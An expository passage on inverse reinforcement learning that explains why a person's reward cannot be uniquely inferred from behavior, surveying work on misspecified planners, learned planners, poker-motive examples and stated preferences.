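Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer uses the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by the two changes above and a positive rescaling. A program that helps Nora in her present home can therefore use either row of the table.

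The ambiguity does matter if Nora buys a better mattress and wakes up rested whatever she did the night before. According to the first row, she should now exercise every evening, and according to the second, she should watch television. The problem is worse if the reward can depend on the next state. With the old mattress, Nora never woke up rested after exercising, so her behavior put no limit on the reward for that outcome. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, wherever an action's results change, the reward learned in the old environment can take any value in the new one.

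Cao and colleagues assume that rewards don't depend on the next state, and they found several ways to remove the ambiguity. One is to watch two people who want the same things but discount the future differently. For Nora's two states, any two different discount rates are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows both rates.

Another is to watch someone whose time is limited. Suppose Nora stays at a hotel for two evenings and nothing she does there matters afterwards, so her choices on the second evening depend only on what she likes at that moment. Suppose also that when she's rested, she exercises 73% of the time on the second evening but only 50% of the time on the first. She must be exercising less on the first evening because of its effect on the second. By the formula, starting the second evening rested is worth about 1.1 points more to her than starting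 it tired. Together with her second-evening choices when she's tired, this determines her whole reward up to a constant. The observer has to assume that she wants the same things on both evenings.

Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward when the two environments or discount rates hardly differ in their effects.

Nora's noisy choices reveal more about her reward than perfect choices would. An optimal person's behavior shows only which action is best in each state, so any reward that keeps the same actions best will fit. How often Nora picks each action also shows how much better one is than the other. Some systematic biases help too, if the observer knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of how much the rewards on either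 side are worth. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

### A slightly wrong planner

Nobody knows exactly how a real person plans, so the results about Nora are useful only if small errors in the assumed planner do little harm. Skalse and Abate defined when assuming the wrong planner is harmless. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the person's real planner. The observer sees g(R) and looks for a reward that would produce the same behavior under f. The assumption is harmless if, whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, for example because they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate also require that the observer would recover an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that g never produces behavior that f could not produce under any reward.

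They proved that f tolerates an error exactly when the real planner has the form

g(R) = f(t(R))

where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the person must act just as the assumed planner would if it had an equivalent reward.

An assumption about noise can be wrong and still pass this test. If Nora's choices are twice as noisy as the observer thinks, the observer infers rewards half as large as hers, but every ranking stays the same.

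Ruth's habit fails it. If her friends are right, she wants to exercise on tired evenings but watches television anyway. A noisily rational person would regularly watch television only if she preferred it, and that preference isn't equivalent to preferring exercise. The observer might at least notice that something is wrong, because a noisily rational person would sometimes exercise when tired and Ruth never does. If she watched television on only 90% of tired evenings, she would look like a noisily rational person who prefers television, and the observer would have no warning.

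This test is pass or fail. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) added a version that measures the distance between rewards, and asked whether a small error in the planner can cause a large error in the reward.

A simple example, which isn't in their papers, suggests that it can. Suppose Nora has to choose just once between exercise and television, and slightly favors exercise, so she would pick it 51.2% of the time. A faint habit lowers this to 48.8%. An observer who overlooks the habit is wrong about her planner by only about 2.5 percentage points, but concludes that she prefers television. If her choices are very noisy, with a λ of 20, exercise is worth one point more to her than television, so the mistake isn't trivial.

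Such reversals happen only when the person's choices are nearly even, and experiments are somewhat encouraging. Skalse and Abate report that in 2021 Chan and colleagues tried many planners from psychology and found that wrong ones could cause large errors, but that the errors shrank as the planners became more accurate. They also report a less encouraging 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, in which the observer was wrong about which options the person was choosing from, and the results were catastrophic in some cases.

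### A short list of planners

An observer can allow for several possible planners rather than assume one, and use the agent's behavior to choose between them. Gridworld experiments by Evans and colleagues show how well this works for three types of agent, any of which may also hold false beliefs.

Alice's stop at the Donut Store could mean either that her choices are very noisy or that she is the Naive type. If she is Naive, her reward has to lie in a narrow range. The Cafe must be worth more to her than the donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the store.

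Beth may have taken the longer route to the Cafe to avoid the donuts, or because she chooses noisily. An observer who doesn't know what she believes also can't rule out that she wanted noodles, walked towards the Noodle Shop without knowing it was closed, and settled for the Cafe. These explanations imply different rewards, and the route alone doesn't show which is right. Telling the program that Beth knows which restaurants are open rules out the noodle explanation, but that information is about her planner and doesn't come from her behavior.

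The result for the agent who ate donuts twice and went to the Cafe once also depended on the prior. When Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, the probability that this agent preferred the Cafe rose above 0.59.

People's explanations of the same routes also depended on background information. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the agent knew the neighborhood, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the Cafe. They rated explanations involving temptation highest. Another 71 people, who got no such information and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation fits only if the Cafe is better than the donut by just the right amount, so it starts out less likely than explanations that fit many different rewards.

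A short list of possible planners lets an observer learn something about both the planner and the reward, as long as the list leaves out anti-rational planners.

Choosing the right situations can reduce how much the observer has to assume. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers separate yes-or-no decisions made without full information. For example, a doctor might treat a patient when the chance of illness is above some threshold, which shows how she weighs needless treatment against missed illness. If every patient is obviously sick or obviously well, almost any threshold leads to the same decisions, so an observer learns little about hers. Her decisions in doubtful cases show where her threshold is. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes the doctor's preferences easier to identify, and that an observer can then identify them exactly without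 assuming that she decides optimally.

We must still assume some limit on her mistakes. A doctor who worries less about missed illness but overestimates every patient's risk by the right amount would treat the same people she does.

### A planner learned from data

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing either a planner or a list. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people usually do. A program that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

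One approach replaces the fixed planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, the network can learn the planner from examples of behavior. The same training method can then hold the planner fixed and search for the reward behind new behavior.

Because of Theorem 1, they had to add assumptions. They always assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then tried two further assumptions separately:

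- The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks and applies it to the rest.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal agent, and then adjusts its planner and its guesses about the reward together.

Both assumptions are reasonable, but both have limits. To know what Ruth wants in some tasks, somebody must already have solved the problem for those tasks, and Shah and colleagues admit that people may have different biases in different tasks. A planner could also respond normally to rewards in the known tasks and ignore them everywhere else, so the method still depends on the network tending to learn simple, uniform planners. Shah and colleagues claim only that it "does not obviously fail". Assuming that people are close to optimal makes the negated pair unlikely, but it also favors the neighbor's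 account of Ruth over her friends' account, because on the neighbor's account she makes no mistakes.

The experiments used simulated agents on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The six kinds of agent were an optimal one, the Naive and Sophisticated discounters, a myopic one that considered only nearby rewards, one that overestimated how likely its moves were to go as planned, and one that underestimated it. Each kind came in a noiseless and a noisily rational version. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations for each of the twelve versions. For the method with known rewards, they revealed the reward in 7,000 of these and had the program infer it in the other 1,000.

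They scored each method by giving its inferred reward to an optimal planner and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the planner earned. They also tested how often the method predicted the agent's actions after the walls had moved.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Reward earned, optimal agent with noise | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
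|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
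| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. The network that assumed an optimal agent did very badly when the agent was noisy, while the two learned planners did reasonably well with every kind of agent.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the loss from planning with a network was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. They based this on the optimal agent, for which the exact formula earned 98.1%. The full results are more favorable to learning. The exact formula was the best method for all six noiseless agents, including the biased ones, but it did so badly with some of the noisy agents that both learned planners beat it on average. Real people are noisy, so the average is probably the more relevant comparison.

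The row with neither assumption is the closest thing to an experimental test of Theorem 1. The network learned the planner and the reward together from a random start. It predicted the optimal agent's actions better than any other method in the table, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. The exact formula recovered nearly all the reward but predicted only about a quarter of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. Even so, choosing between these methods by how well they predicted behavior would have meant picking the one that learned least about what the agent wanted.

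These figures depend on the neural planners available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected better planners to improve both methods. The experiments had no human participants. Armstrong and Mindermann cited an anonymous draft of this work in 2018 and called it "a promising first try" at finding assumptions weaker than noisy rationality but stronger than simplicity.

### The same call from opposite motives

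The other way to get around Theorem 1 is to look at something besides actions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, one of 990 possible hands, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money already bet, but she calls, so the better hand wins.

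She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. In both cases she acts rationally on her own estimate of Bob's cards, and Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each:

- The program for money estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above one half.
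- The program for love estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior, and calls if it is below one half.

With these cards and a confident Bob, both programs call. An observer could tell what Alice wanted by reading her program, but not from the call alone.

In this example, seeing more behavior would also help us tell the programs apart. If Alice had poor cards and Bob were just as confident, the program for money would fold and the program for love would call. But even if we knew which program she runs, we still wouldn't know what she wants. Suppose we rename the estimate in the program for money from "chance of winning" to "chance of losing". The program makes the same decision in every hand, but it now looks like the program of a woman who wants to lose and mistakes good hands for bad ones and bad hands for good ones.

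Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this difficulty. Reading Alice's program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain have no such names. An observer could study how the program arrives at its estimate. If it counts the hands that Alice's cards would beat, most of us would say it estimates her chance of winning, whatever the variable is called. This is convincing, but it adds an assumption about what makes something inside a person represent something outside.

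They also concede that in practice we could learn Alice's motive by watching her in other situations, such as a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. If she folded when she was sure to win, we would stop believing that she wanted the money. But they argue that we can conclude this only because we already assume a great deal about how people's wants affect their actions.

### What people say they want

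The obvious approach is to ask Ruth what she wants. Suppose she says she'd like to exercise even when she's tired. Her friends will think this settles the matter.

But speaking is also an action. If the states include being asked a question, Ruth's policy includes her answer, and the indifferent planner returns that answer, like the rest of her policy, whatever the reward is. As behavior alone, her statement therefore fits every reward. It becomes evidence about her reward only if the observer assumes some connection between what people want and what they say.

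That assumption can have a large effect. Suppose the observer thinks that the friends and the neighbor are equally likely to be right, and that Ruth would describe her wants correctly nine times out of ten in either case. One sentence from her in support of the friends' account raises its probability from 50% to 90%. When all planners were equally likely, watching a lifetime of Ruth's evenings didn't change the observer's opinion about the reward.

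The figure of nine out of ten is hard to justify. Besides the effect of question order, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often fail to see their own biases. Checking how often Ruth's statements are correct would require some other way of knowing what she wants. And when statements conflict with behavior, as with the smoker who regrets every cigarette, the observer has to decide how much weight to give each. Still, hardly anyone doubts that people's statements about their wants are right more often than wrong, and even this weak assumption makes the friends' account more likely than its mirror image.

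Skalse and colleagues studied an observer who repeatedly asks someone which of two short stretches of behavior is better, when the answers follow the exponential rule for noisy choices. With unlimited answers, the observer learns the exact reward for everything that can happen. This is more than anyone could learn by watching a noisily rational person in one environment, because the comparisons rule out potential shaping and even adding a constant. They rule out the constant because the person also compares single actions with doing nothing, which earns zero.

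As with Nora's percentages, the extra information comes from the noise. Someone who always named the better option would reveal the order of her preferences but not always their size. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If Ruth tends to give the answer that makes her sound athletic, her comparisons have the same fault as her evenings, because both depend on an unknown habit as well as on what she wants.

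Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and that their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to programs, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that none of them learned from watching behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a program given a small number of them could learn the rest from enough data.
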